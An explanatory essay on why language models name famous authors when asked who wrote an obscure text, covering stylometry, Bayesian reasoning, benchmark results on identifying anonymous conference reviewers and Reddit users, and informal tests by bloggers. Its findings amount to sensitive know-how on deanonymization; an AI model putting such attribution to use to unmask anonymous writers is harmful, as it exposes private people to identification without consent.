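# Why language models name famous authors when asked who wrote an obscure text

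## What does it take to say who wrote a text?

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding who wrote a text from the text itself. Literary scholars use it on anonymous novels and on ancient works credited to the wrong author, and investigators use it to link accounts on different websites or to detect plagiarism. Most of this work uses stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which compares how often features such as common words, punctuation marks and short runs of characters appear in different texts.

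People can now try a much easier method, which is to paste a passage into a chat window and ask a large language model who wrote it. The answer is sometimes right, even for little-known writers. At other times the model names a well-known writer who had nothing to do with the passage. These errors are easier to understand after looking at what a statistician with good data must do to identify an author.

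The classic study, Mosteller and Wallace's *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), had very good data. It examined the Federalist papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to twelve of them. Sentence length did not distinguish the two men, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace counted such small words, whose rate hardly depends on the topic, and attributed all twelve papers to Madison. They had some 94,000 words of Hamilton's known writing and 114,000 of Madison's, and historians had already narrowed the candidates to two.

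Few cases meet all the usual requirements for identifying an author, which Wang (2023) lists in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*: one author per text, several thousand words of known writing from each candidate, at least several hundred words in the disputed text, a rough match in genre and circumstances between the known and disputed writing, and no heavy editing by someone else.

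### Closed sets, open sets and verification

Suppose a small quarterly once printed an unsigned essay about a drained canal. The editor is dead, but the account book shows payments that year to three essayists, Harrow, Pell and Quint, who all left plenty of signed work.

If the account book is complete, one of the three wrote the essay. Finding out which one is called closed-set attribution, because the true author is assumed to be on a given list of candidates. A method scores each candidate's signed work against the essay and picks the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a candidate can win with a low score. In a demonstration by Wang with 17 candidates and about 6,500 words from each, a simple classifier ranked the true author first with a probability of roughly 0.18, compared with 0.06 by chance. This counts as a success in closed-set attribution, even though the classifier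 gave a probability of more than 0.8 that someone else on the list was the author.

Now suppose that the quarterly sometimes paid in cash and kept no record. The author may then be a fourth person, and the problem becomes open-set attribution, in which the true author may be missing from the list and "none of these" must be a possible answer. A closed-set method would still name Harrow, Pell or Quint, and its output would not reveal the mistake. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) explain in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* that an open-set method also needs a minimum score below which it names nobody, and that this minimum has to work for every text the method is given. Wang points out that the closed-set assumption can be impossible to meet for historical documents, because nobody can draw up a complete list of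 candidates.

Or perhaps the editor's niece has always suspected Quint and wants a yes or no answer. Deciding whether one particular person wrote a text is called authorship verification. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) treats verification as attribution with a single candidate, and notes that attribution can be broken down into a series of verifications. If the answers for Harrow, Pell and Quint are all "no", the result is the same as the open-set answer "none of these". Separate questions can also produce two yeses for one essay, which a closed-set method never does.

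Someone who pastes the canal essay into a chat window and asks who wrote it supplies neither a list of possible authors nor any signed work. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, call this an open-world task, because the possible answers are countless. In one experiment, they gave Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the company Anthropic, 2,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. With no list, it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. With the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and an instruction that the author must be on it, the figure rose to 76%. The instruction was false for about 16% of the reviews, because their reviewers had kept their names off the public list, so any name the model chose from the list for those reviews was wrong.

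### How a language model arrives at a name

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust it to get better at predicting each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This teaches the model a good deal about writers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) observes that predicting how a web forum discussion will continue requires simulating the people in it, including their writing styles. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that "the strongest predictor of which tokens come next is who is writing". The post argues for this but concedes that most of its evidence was anecdotal. Desai and colleagues have since run experiments that measure how well models can tell who is writing.

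A writer's exposure is how much of their text and how many mentions of them a model saw in training. A writer can have a lot of one and little of the other. A regular on a hobby forum may have written thousands of comments that nobody ever discussed, while a novelist may appear more often in reviews, syllabuses and obituaries than in pages of their own prose. To correctly name the author of an unsigned passage, a model needs some link between the writer's style or subjects and the writer's name.

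The model again uses prediction to produce the name. Given the passage and the question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so a surname is generated piece by piece. Many current models write out some reasoning first, which gives them more text to base later tokens on, but they still generate the name in the same way. The model never has to compare the passage with a candidate's signed work, as the stylometrist does, and it has no list of candidates to work through. It generates a statement that the author is unknown only if those words are probable enough at that point in the text.

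How likely a model is to name an author depends partly on what kind of model it is. A base model is trained only to continue text. If it is given the canal essay followed by the words "The author of this essay is", it will continue as documents containing those words tend to, most likely with a name. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further to answer as an assistant. As Marks and colleagues describe it, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it until the assistant's replies are more like the ones they want. The reply is still a continuation. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the request fills the user's part of a dialogue and the model completes the assistant's part. The further training promotes knowledgeable and helpful replies and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. The reply "I cannot tell who wrote this"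 might be treated as either helpful or ineffective, depending on the grader.

*Truesight* raises the possibility that chat training also teaches models to withhold personal details they could infer. So a chat model may decline to name an author it could plausibly identify, or give a name with no basis for it.

### Bayes' rule for authors

Two quite different things can make a name a good answer. The text may read like that person's work, or the person may have been a strong candidate before anyone looked at the text. Bayes' rule combines them:

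P(author | text) ∝ P(text | author) × P(author)

The vertical bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability that a person wrote the text, after we have read it, is proportional to the probability that this person would have written such a text, multiplied by the probability we gave this person before reading it. P(text | author) is the likelihood, and P(author) is the prior.

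Language models can be used to approximate the likelihood. For *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small, older language model, from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. If a copy were trained on Harrow's writing, how well it predicted the canal essay would be a rough measure of how probable the essay is if Harrow wrote it. The same method confirmed that the fifteenth Oz book, originally credited to L. Frank Baum, was written by the less famous Ruth Plumly Thompson.

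The prior is harder to pin down because people can reasonably disagree about it. Mosteller and Wallace multiplied the initial odds between Hamilton and Madison by a likelihood ratio to get the final odds. They allowed that an outsider might start at even odds and a historian with strong odds one way or the other, but they spent most of their effort on the likelihoods, since enough evidence from the text overwhelms almost any starting point. Jeong and Rockova, who reanalysed the Federalist papers with modern tools in *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), give the same reason. This reasoning holds for long texts by men whose habits are on record. With a short passage by a writer who left few traces, the likelihoods of many candidates may be nearly equal, so the answer depends mostly on the prior.

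The products are only proportional to the probabilities. To get the probabilities, one divides each product by the sum of the products for everybody who might have written the text. In the closed-set version of the canal case, that sum has three terms, one each for Harrow, Pell and Quint. The open-set version needs another term for "someone else", with its own prior and likelihood, and the likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody knows how an unidentified person writes. Without that term, the three candidates' probabilities still add up to one, even if all three fit the essay badly. If Quint fits slightly less badly than the others on each of several hundred word counts, the calculation can give Quint a probability close to one.

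The rule is a useful standard of comparison even if a language model does not carry out this multiplication internally. It distinguishes a name that the passage supports from one that was already likely without the passage.

### Right name, wrong name, no name

A model asked who wrote a text can give the right name, a wrong name or no name. Abstention means declining to name anyone because the evidence is too weak. Accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of texts for which the model gives the right name, so it doesn't separate wrong names from cases where the model gives no name.

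Two models could each read 100 unsigned essays and name the writer of 40 correctly. For the remaining 60, one might give wrong names and the other no name. Both would have an accuracy of 40%, but the first would have credited up to 60 people with essays they did not write. Accuracy on only the answered essays would separate the two (40% against 100%), but a model could also score 100% on that measure by answering a single easy question and skipping the rest. A reader therefore needs at least two of the three shares (correct, wrong and unanswered) to tell how a model performed.

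Desai and colleagues mostly report accuracy on the texts that models answered, leaving out refusals and invalid replies. They also report that Fable 5.2 named nobody on 6.9% of documents, and that Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model from the same company, named nobody on 6.0%. Those shares include answers blocked by the provider's filters, so the models themselves declined to name anyone even less often. But the prompt asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, so the figures don't measure how often the same models would abstain if the prompt left them free to.

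A model can give the right name without recognising the author. If it answers "M. R. James" for every English ghost story, it will be correct whenever James wrote the story. A known name given when the model has not recognised the author is a fallback answer. To tell recognition from lucky guessing, researchers need to test the model on texts by many writers, including obscure ones, and check which names it gives when it is wrong.

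### What counts as famous

"Famous" here means widely mentioned in public text, regardless of merit. Sales, prizes and academic rank matter only so far as they get people to write the name down. There is some support for measuring fame this way. Desai and colleagues compared several ways of predicting which of the conference reviewers Fable 5.2 would identify. The best predictor, though still weak, was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine learning conference in a large open collection of training text. This had a correlation of 0.31 with the model's success, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for citations.

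A writer can also be famous only within one community. Desai and colleagues measured visibility differently in each setting. For fiction, they used a writer's total number of reader ratings on the book site Goodreads. For the discussion site Reddit, they used the number of posts and comments a user had made in one particular forum over the past year. Someone with several hundred posts in a forum about the programming language C++ may be well known only there, and the leading researcher in a narrow field may be well known only to other specialists. If a model attributes a doctoral student's anonymous review to that researcher, specialists will see that it has picked the most famous name available, but an outsider will recognize neither name. Counting famous-name errors therefore requires measuring how often writers are mentioned within the community that the text came from.

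## Whose writing can current models recognise?

A correct answer shows that a model recognised a writer only if the model was not trained on the same text with the writer's name attached. Desai and colleagues therefore collected 18,677 texts of six kinds, all either private or too new for the training data. The private ones are 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The new ones are 1,559 reviews from 47 journals with open peer review, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words each. All the new texts went online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is in June.

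Each model received one text at a time, with no web search, writing samples or list of candidates. The researchers first removed bylines, bibliographies, acknowledgements and author biographies, but left in-text citations. They sent the texts through the companies' programming interfaces rather than chat apps. In an early run, the coding tool Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person. People who paste their own writing into a chatbot while logged in may get the right name because the chatbot has access to their account details.

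The table gives the percentage of answered texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted as right.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
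| New journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| New papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| New stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Lucky guessing cannot produce the higher figures. The ICML reviewers wrote about 4.5 reviews each, so a model that gave the same name for every review would typically be right 0.03% of the time. But ICML reviewers are unusually visible, because they tend to be published researchers and much of their writing is free to read online.

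The journal reviews score low partly because many of them were mostly written by AI. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classed 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the remaining 789. It did better still on reviews for the Nature family of journals, whose reviewers are often prominent, naming the reviewer for 78%.

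Any limit these tests found may soon be out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and the newer model identified nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments.

### Accuracy rises with exposure

Nobody outside the companies that train these models can count how often a writer appears in the training data, so Desai and colleagues compared accuracy with Goodreads ratings and Reddit activity instead.

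| Writer's visibility | Texts | Fable 5.2 (% right) | Opus 5.5 (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: no Goodreads profile | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| Stories: under 100 ratings | 39 | 18 | 3 |
| Stories: 100 to 999 ratings | 34 | 24 | 9 |
| Stories: 1,000 to 10,000 ratings | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Stories: over 10,000 ratings | 34 | 100 | 91 |
| Reddit: no earlier activity | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Reddit: 1 to 50 posts and comments | 569 | 13 | 7 |
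| Reddit: 51 to 200 | 254 | 33 | 18 |
| Reddit: 201 to 500 | 223 | 54 | 29 |
| Reddit: over 500 | 165 | 69 | 36 |

Fable 5.2's perfect score for well-known authors is based on only 34 stories, so the true rate could be several points lower. The stories were by 24 different people, so the model could not have achieved that score by repeatedly answering with one or two names. Text length may explain some of the rise in accuracy for better-known authors. Fable 5.2 identified 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so if better-known authors published longer pieces, that would also have made them easier to identify.

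The six people who contributed private reviews do similar work. Opus 5.5 named the right person for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior contributors and 23% of those by the other four. With only six people, this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern in the table.

Activity is an imperfect measure of exposure, because a model can only learn from the forums its developer included in the training data. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in a forum where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may have favoured programming forums because such text makes models better at coding.

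The most accurate predictor of whether a model would name the right author was the model's own familiarity rating for that person. To get this rating, the researchers gave the model only a name or username, asked it twice how well it knew the person on a scale from 0 to 3, and averaged the answers. Opus 5.5 named the right author for 1 of 135 stories by writers it rated below 1.5, and for 40 of the other 71. It was right on 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated 2.5 or higher. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0, and was right on 76% of reviews by those it had rated 3.

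If we pick one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity about 78% of the time. One model's ratings also help predict which writers another model can identify. When Desai and colleagues sorted the stories by Gemini 4 Argon's ratings, Opus 5.5 again got 1 of 135 right in the unfamiliar group and 40 of 71 in the familiar one. The rating therefore seems to reflect how present a writer is in public text more than a peculiarity of one model.

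The rating misses some people whose writing the model can recognise. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Argon attributed correctly, 70 came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. If nobody discusses a prolific commenter, a model may link the commenter's style to their username but produce almost no information when given the username alone.

### Rare facts and the value of reasoning

Research on trivia questions first made the dependence on exposure clear. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model of that period, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents, and more than 55% with around 10,000.

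To check that the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. People given the background text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions were not simply harder. The researchers estimated from the trend across model sizes that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rare facts.

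Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using about 14,000 questions and measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. Three models of very different sizes scored between 15% and 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions. Questions about who wrote a work were among those with low accuracy, and the larger models' results on them depended strongly on popularity.

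The pessimism about size has not held up. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as recalled only if the model could answer plain questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

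Rarity now affects recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because it only covers subjects that someone thought worth an article. A writer with no article and few readers may have left nothing for a model to store.

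Calderon and colleagues also found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When models could pick the answer from several choices, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Naming an author may be a reversed question, since a byline usually comes before the text. That would help explain why the list of ICML reviewers raised Fable 5.2's accuracy so much, because the model only had to pick a name from it.

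Reasoning before answering helps a model recall some of the facts that it has stored but cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that, with reasoning, models built for it got 40% to 65% of such facts right, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Desai and colleagues found much the same with writers. They varied the reasoning effort on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and grouped the accounts by familiarity rating. The table shows the percentage that each Claude model got right at the lowest and highest reasoning effort.

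| How well the model knew the account | Fable 5.2, lowest | Fable 5.2, highest | Opus 5.5, lowest | Opus 5.5, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A little familiar | 8 | 38 | 11 | 34 |
| Moderately familiar | 70 | 85 | 61 | 76 |
| Very familiar | 88 | 89 | 76 | 88 |

More reasoning helped most with accounts that the models knew a little, although for Fable 5.2 that group had only 19 accounts. Fable 5.2 named very familiar users almost as often with little reasoning as with a lot. It named no unfamiliar users correctly until the highest reasoning setting, where it named only a small share of them.

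More reasoning can also lead to wrong answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, confirmed that reasoning helps models produce simple facts that they otherwise almost never produce. But they also showed that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. A model that reasons at length about a stranger's essay has little true information to draw on and many chances to invent facts.

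### Subject matter and wording

A model might identify a scientist's paper just by knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 new papers that Pangram classed as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one early in their career and one senior. It named at least one co-author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 76%.

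For papers, most of the successes need only the title and abstract. The further rise to 76% may not come from style, because the full text also contains citations, and researchers cite themselves. Fable 5.2 named an author for 72% of the papers with self-citations and 42% of those without.

With reviews, by contrast, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, but 28% of the time from the review itself. Many people are qualified to review any one paper, so its topic does little to identify the reviewer, and the model has to rely on what the reviewer wrote. Some of what reviewers write is still subject matter, such as citations of their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of the others, but only about one review in fifteen contained such a citation.

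To separate wording from content more directly, Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite the texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the contributed private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. So the model seems to recognise researchers' papers mainly by content, and their reviews largely by style.

### Why short quotations are a different test

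In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) report much lower accuracy. They asked 11 models who wrote quotations of 5 to 30 words, again with no list of candidates. Their benchmark, AttriBench, has two sets, each with nearly 8,000 quotations by roughly 3,000 authors. They built it to compare how models treat authors of different races and genders, so they matched authors across groups by fame, measured by the number of Google results for each name. They left out anyone with fewer than 1,000 results and took at most ten quotations from each author.

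The strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right author for about 25% to 27% of the quotations in one set and 21% to 23% in the other. At least six of the eleven models scored below 10% on both sets. Accuracy rose with fame in every model, and the link was strongest in the best ones. Google results are a crude measure of fame, but they correlated well (0.85 and 0.77) with how often the same names occur in Dolma, an open collection of training text.

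Even among equally famous authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified white men about ten percentage points more often than people from the other groups in the same set. Berman and colleagues checked whether white men's quotations appear online with their authors' names more often than other people's. They found no such difference, so the gap remains unexplained.

AttriBench's 27% and Fable 5.2's 55% can't be compared to measure progress. The AttriBench models are older, and they ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, which reduces recall. More importantly, a quotation is too short to show much of a writer's style. Even at Hamilton's rate of using "upon", a 30-word quotation would contain the word only 0.09 times on average. A model that correctly attributes a quotation has most likely stored that sentence along with the name, which makes the task close to a trivia question.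 If it hasn't stored the sentence, it may name someone who seems likely to have said such a thing, as Berman and colleagues point out.

A model can't have memorised a private review or a brand-new story, so it has to connect the text with the author's other writing or with what others have written about the author. In September 2026 *The New Yorker* published Joyce Carol Oates's story "Lost Child". Fable 5.2 could not have seen the story in training, but it named Oates, citing the fragmentary sentences with missing subjects and how they suited the theme.

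A model can be able to attribute a well-known quotation without being able to recognise its author's other writing. For example, it might correctly attribute an obscure poet's line in AttriBench if the line appears on thousands of posters, but fail to identify who wrote the same poet's unpublished letters.

### When the model barely knows the writer

The overall accuracy figures depend heavily on whose texts the researchers collected. Of the Reddit comments that Opus 5.5 answered, 397 came from accounts with a familiarity rating of at least 1.5, and it got 173 of them right. The other 840 came from accounts with lower ratings, and it got 35 right. Its overall accuracy was 17%. A sample drawn entirely from the second group would have given 4%, and a sample of stories by unfamiliar writers less than 1%.

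Most people who write are much closer to that second group than to the well-known novelists. If Harrow, Pell and Quint published only in small quarterlies that never went online, a model has almost no chance of finding the author of the canal essay among them. Any name it gives will almost certainly be wrong, however good its record with ICML reviewers. The person asking usually cannot tell whether the model recognises the writer, because it can give a name in the same form either way.

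Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments and got five valid answers for 1,240 of them. The model named the right user all five times for 310 comments, never for 784, and in only some runs for the other 146. It was right every time on 93% of comments by the users most familiar to it, but on only 0.4% of comments by users it had rated 0.

The wrong answers were much less consistent than the right ones. Fable 5.2 got 784 comments wrong every time, but it gave the same answer each time for only 94 of them.

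## When models are wrong, do they name famous writers?

Models recognise well-known authors far more often than obscure ones, but that does not show which names they give when they are wrong. A model could identify every famous author correctly and still spread its wrong answers evenly over novelists, journalists and hobbyists. To find out whether wrong answers favour famous writers, researchers have to collect the wrong names and measure how famous each one is.

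Researchers also need something to compare the wrong names with. A comparison with the true author is almost certain to support the claim that models name famous writers. Models fail mostly on texts by little-known writers, and the names they have learned are mostly ones that came up often in training. Even a model that picked at random from all the writers it knew would usually name someone better known than the true author.

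It is fairer to compare the model's wrong answers with other people who could plausibly have written the text. Suppose a model gives wrong names for 100 unsigned essays about waterways, all by writers whose names appear on about 50 web pages each. If the names it gives typically appear on 5,000 pages, they are much better known than the real writers. But if the waterways writers it could have named also typically appear on 5,000 pages, its answers aren't skewed toward the famous ones. If its answers typically appear on 200,000 pages, they are. The comparison should also allow for how much each person writes, because someone who publishes fifty essays a year is more likely to have written an unsigned one than someone who publishes one.

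No published study appears to measure how famous the names are that chat models wrongly give. Berman and colleagues had most of the necessary data (a fame score for each author and a record of which answers gave a wrong name), but they did not report how famous the wrong names were. Most of the direct evidence for chat models comes from writers who tested them on their own work and posted the results.

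### Two informal tests

Before publishing a new post, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gave it to ten chat models from 2025 and asked who wrote it. Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly. Five others (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3) named Scott Alexander, who writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten. The other three named Nate Soares (an AI safety researcher), Dan Luu (a programmer with a widely read blog) and Dwarkesh Patel (a podcaster).

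Dynomight then repeated the test with a note in the prompt that the author was not Scott Alexander. He did not save the results, but remembered that Claude was still right, Kimi K2 changed its correct answer to the single letter "A", and all the other models were still wrong. Some switched from Alexander to another blogger, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, but several still answered Scott Alexander. A model that repeats a name the prompt has ruled out must have a very strong bias towards that name, but the bias could come from Alexander's fame or from something in the post.

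This looks like good evidence for the claim, but it is only one text. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so the five matching answers are not independent. If this post read like one of Alexander's, all five models could have made the same mistake. Dynomight is also not obscure. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, received the post followed by the word "Author:" and answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", a spelling that once appeared in the blog's subscription form. So the test shows models confusing a fairly well-known blogger with a better-known one. The essayist Gwern had earlier described a similar drift towards "random bigwigs" in chat models' guesses.

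The journalist Kelsey Piper tried a wider range of texts in April 2026. She used several kinds of unpublished writing, turned off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and worked in incognito mode (Piper, 2026, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*).

| Piper's text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column on a Ukrainian television comedy | right | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
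| Report on a school pupil's progress | right | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | right | right | Ursula Vernon |
| Part of a fantasy novel | right | K. J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | right | right | not reported |

A week earlier, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had attributed the film review to the critic Elizabeth Sandifer. All seven wrong answers, including this one, named different people.

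All seven are published writers, but none is among the most famous people a model could have named. If fame alone determined the answer, ChatGPT could have credited the novel to George R. R. Martin. Most of the answers look like established writers in the right genre. Yglesias writes political columns, deBoer writes about education, and Parker writes fantasy. Gemini's choice of Vernon, a novelist, for a film review does not fit that pattern.

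Piper joked that ChatGPT had flattered her by taking her for a real fantasy novelist. But as a journalist, she is about as well known as several of the people the models named. Her test shows what happens when a model fails to recognise a prominent writer, but the claim is about obscure writers.

### Wrong names from the writer's own circle

Piper tried a few writers with little public work. One close friend let her use messages from a private Discord channel. Claude Opus 4.7 did not identify the friend, but it named two other people in the same channel, one of whom was Piper. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends, and it attributed a different friend's writing to yet another member of the group. Piper's explanation is that friends pick up one another's stylistic habits.

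These errors suggest that Claude doesn't simply prefer famous people, because it could have named many writers better known than the members of one Discord channel. But the two people it named first both had more writing online than the friend who wrote the messages. Claude may have been naming the most visible person among those whose writing resembled the messages.

A model's second guess can also come from the author's own circle. When the blogger jefftk (2026) tested unpublished paragraphs of his own in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, Claude Opus 4.7 got one of them right and named his wife, Julia Wise, as its second guess. ChatGPT may also have picked someone from the author's circle when it named Yglesias in Piper's main test. Yglesias is a famous columnist, and he had recently appeared on the podcast of *The Argument*, the magazine that published Piper's article. We can't tell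 from one answer whether ChatGPT named him because of his fame or his professional connection to Piper.

This is a general problem with tests by well-known writers, because their colleagues and friends tend to be well known too. A model that confuses them with somebody similar will often name somebody famous. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers repeated Piper's test successfully. But Chivers is also a prominent writer, and he used a passage from his 2019 book, which Claude may have seen in training.

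People are also more likely to notice and post errors that name famous writers. If a chatbot attributes a blogger's draft to Scott Alexander, the blogger recognises the name and may think the mistake is worth posting. If it names someone unknown, the blogger may assume that the model made the name up and forget about it.

Famous names can also come from the user's own settings. When a reader of Piper's article tested Opus 4.7, it kept attributing Piper's text to Scott Alexander and Yglesias, even in incognito mode. The reader then noticed that most of the guesses came from a list of writers saved in the app's personal preferences. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. If the reader hadn't noticed the list, the earlier guesses would have looked like typical famous-name errors.

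Another common weakness is asking each question only once. One commenter on Dynomight's test said this made the results hard to use, and suggested asking each model the same question three to five times. Repetition would show whether "Scott Alexander" was a model's usual answer or one of several it might have given.

Models also sometimes pass over a famous name and correctly pick a less famous one. Carrigan, in *Ask an LLM*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a draft page that cited the prominent social theorist Margaret Archer. The model inferred from the citation that the author was probably a sociologist in Britain, and then named Mark Carrigan. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, found that Claude could reliably identify his writing even while stating that it did not know who he was. The follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused the task more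 often than Opus 4.7 and never named Stevens, who describes himself as a very minor presence online. The successful identifications don't show what a model does when it fails, but they do show that a model won't always choose a celebrity when the true author is little known. Results for one version also may not apply to the next.

### Studies of novels and plays

Larger tests on literature have mostly used models that are now old. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) divided ten popular books into 400-word passages, asked three open models who wrote each one, and checked a sample of the answers by hand. In that sample, one model, Mixtral 8x7B, named the correct author for all 162 Jane Austen passages and all 162 Charles Dickens passages.

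All three models did badly on Tobias Smollett, an eighteenth-century novelist. The table combines the results for passages from his three books.

| Model | Right | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87 | 381 | 18 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7 | 345 | 134 |
| Gemma-7B | 0 | 217 | 269 |

Smollett's books had about twice as many downloads from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, as Dickens's *Great Expectations*. So recent downloads are a poor guide to which authors a model will recognise. The table also shows that Mixtral nearly always gave a wrong name when it failed to identify Smollett, while Gemma more often gave no name.

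Adewumi and colleagues labelled every wrong name as "others". In one published example, LLaMA-2 attributed a passage to Jonathan Swift and said it came from *Gulliver's Travels*, which was not one of the ten books. Swift is much more famous than Smollett, but we can't identify the hundreds of other wrong names from one example.

In *T5 meets Tybalt*, Hicke and Mimno (2023) counted the wrong names that a language model gave. They fine-tuned T5, an older model from Google, which means they trained it further on a narrow task. It had to name the author of short speeches from English plays of the 1500s and 1600s, in effect choosing among 23 playwrights. The largest version was right on 53% of speeches from plays it had partly seen during fine-tuning, and on 33% of speeches from plays it had not seen then.

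More than a quarter of T5's wrong answers named Thomas Heywood or James Shirley. Hicke and Mimno call such authors scapegoats. T5 wrongly named playwrights more often when they had more plays in the collection, with a correlation of 0.86. This supports the idea that a model falls back on names it has seen often. But Shakespeare and Ben Jonson, two of the most famous playwrights in the collection, received fewer wrong attributions than their number of plays would predict. Hicke and Mimno suggest that T5 had already learned their work in its original training and so was better at distinguishing it from other playwrights' work. If so, training on a famous author's work can make a model less likely to name that author by mistake.

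The result changed when Hicke and Mimno gave the same model plays by playwrights outside the 23. Its most common answer was still Heywood for plays from the 1500s and 1600s, but it was Shakespeare for later plays. The model attributed nearly half of the speeches by a typical playwright of the 1800s or 1900s to Shakespeare. If each play is assigned to the author the model named for the most speeches, 97% of the twentieth-century plays go to him. Hicke and Mimno read this as a possible sign of his lasting influence on drama. It is also what we would expect from a model that gives the most famous name when a text is unlike anything it has learned, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

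In a later study, *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) fine-tuned several language models on the same number of sentences from each of 27 novelists. George Gissing was among the two most common wrong answers for every model, although he was the sixth least famous of the 27, judging by the length of his Wikipedia page. His use of common words was close to the group's average, which may make many sentences resemble his.

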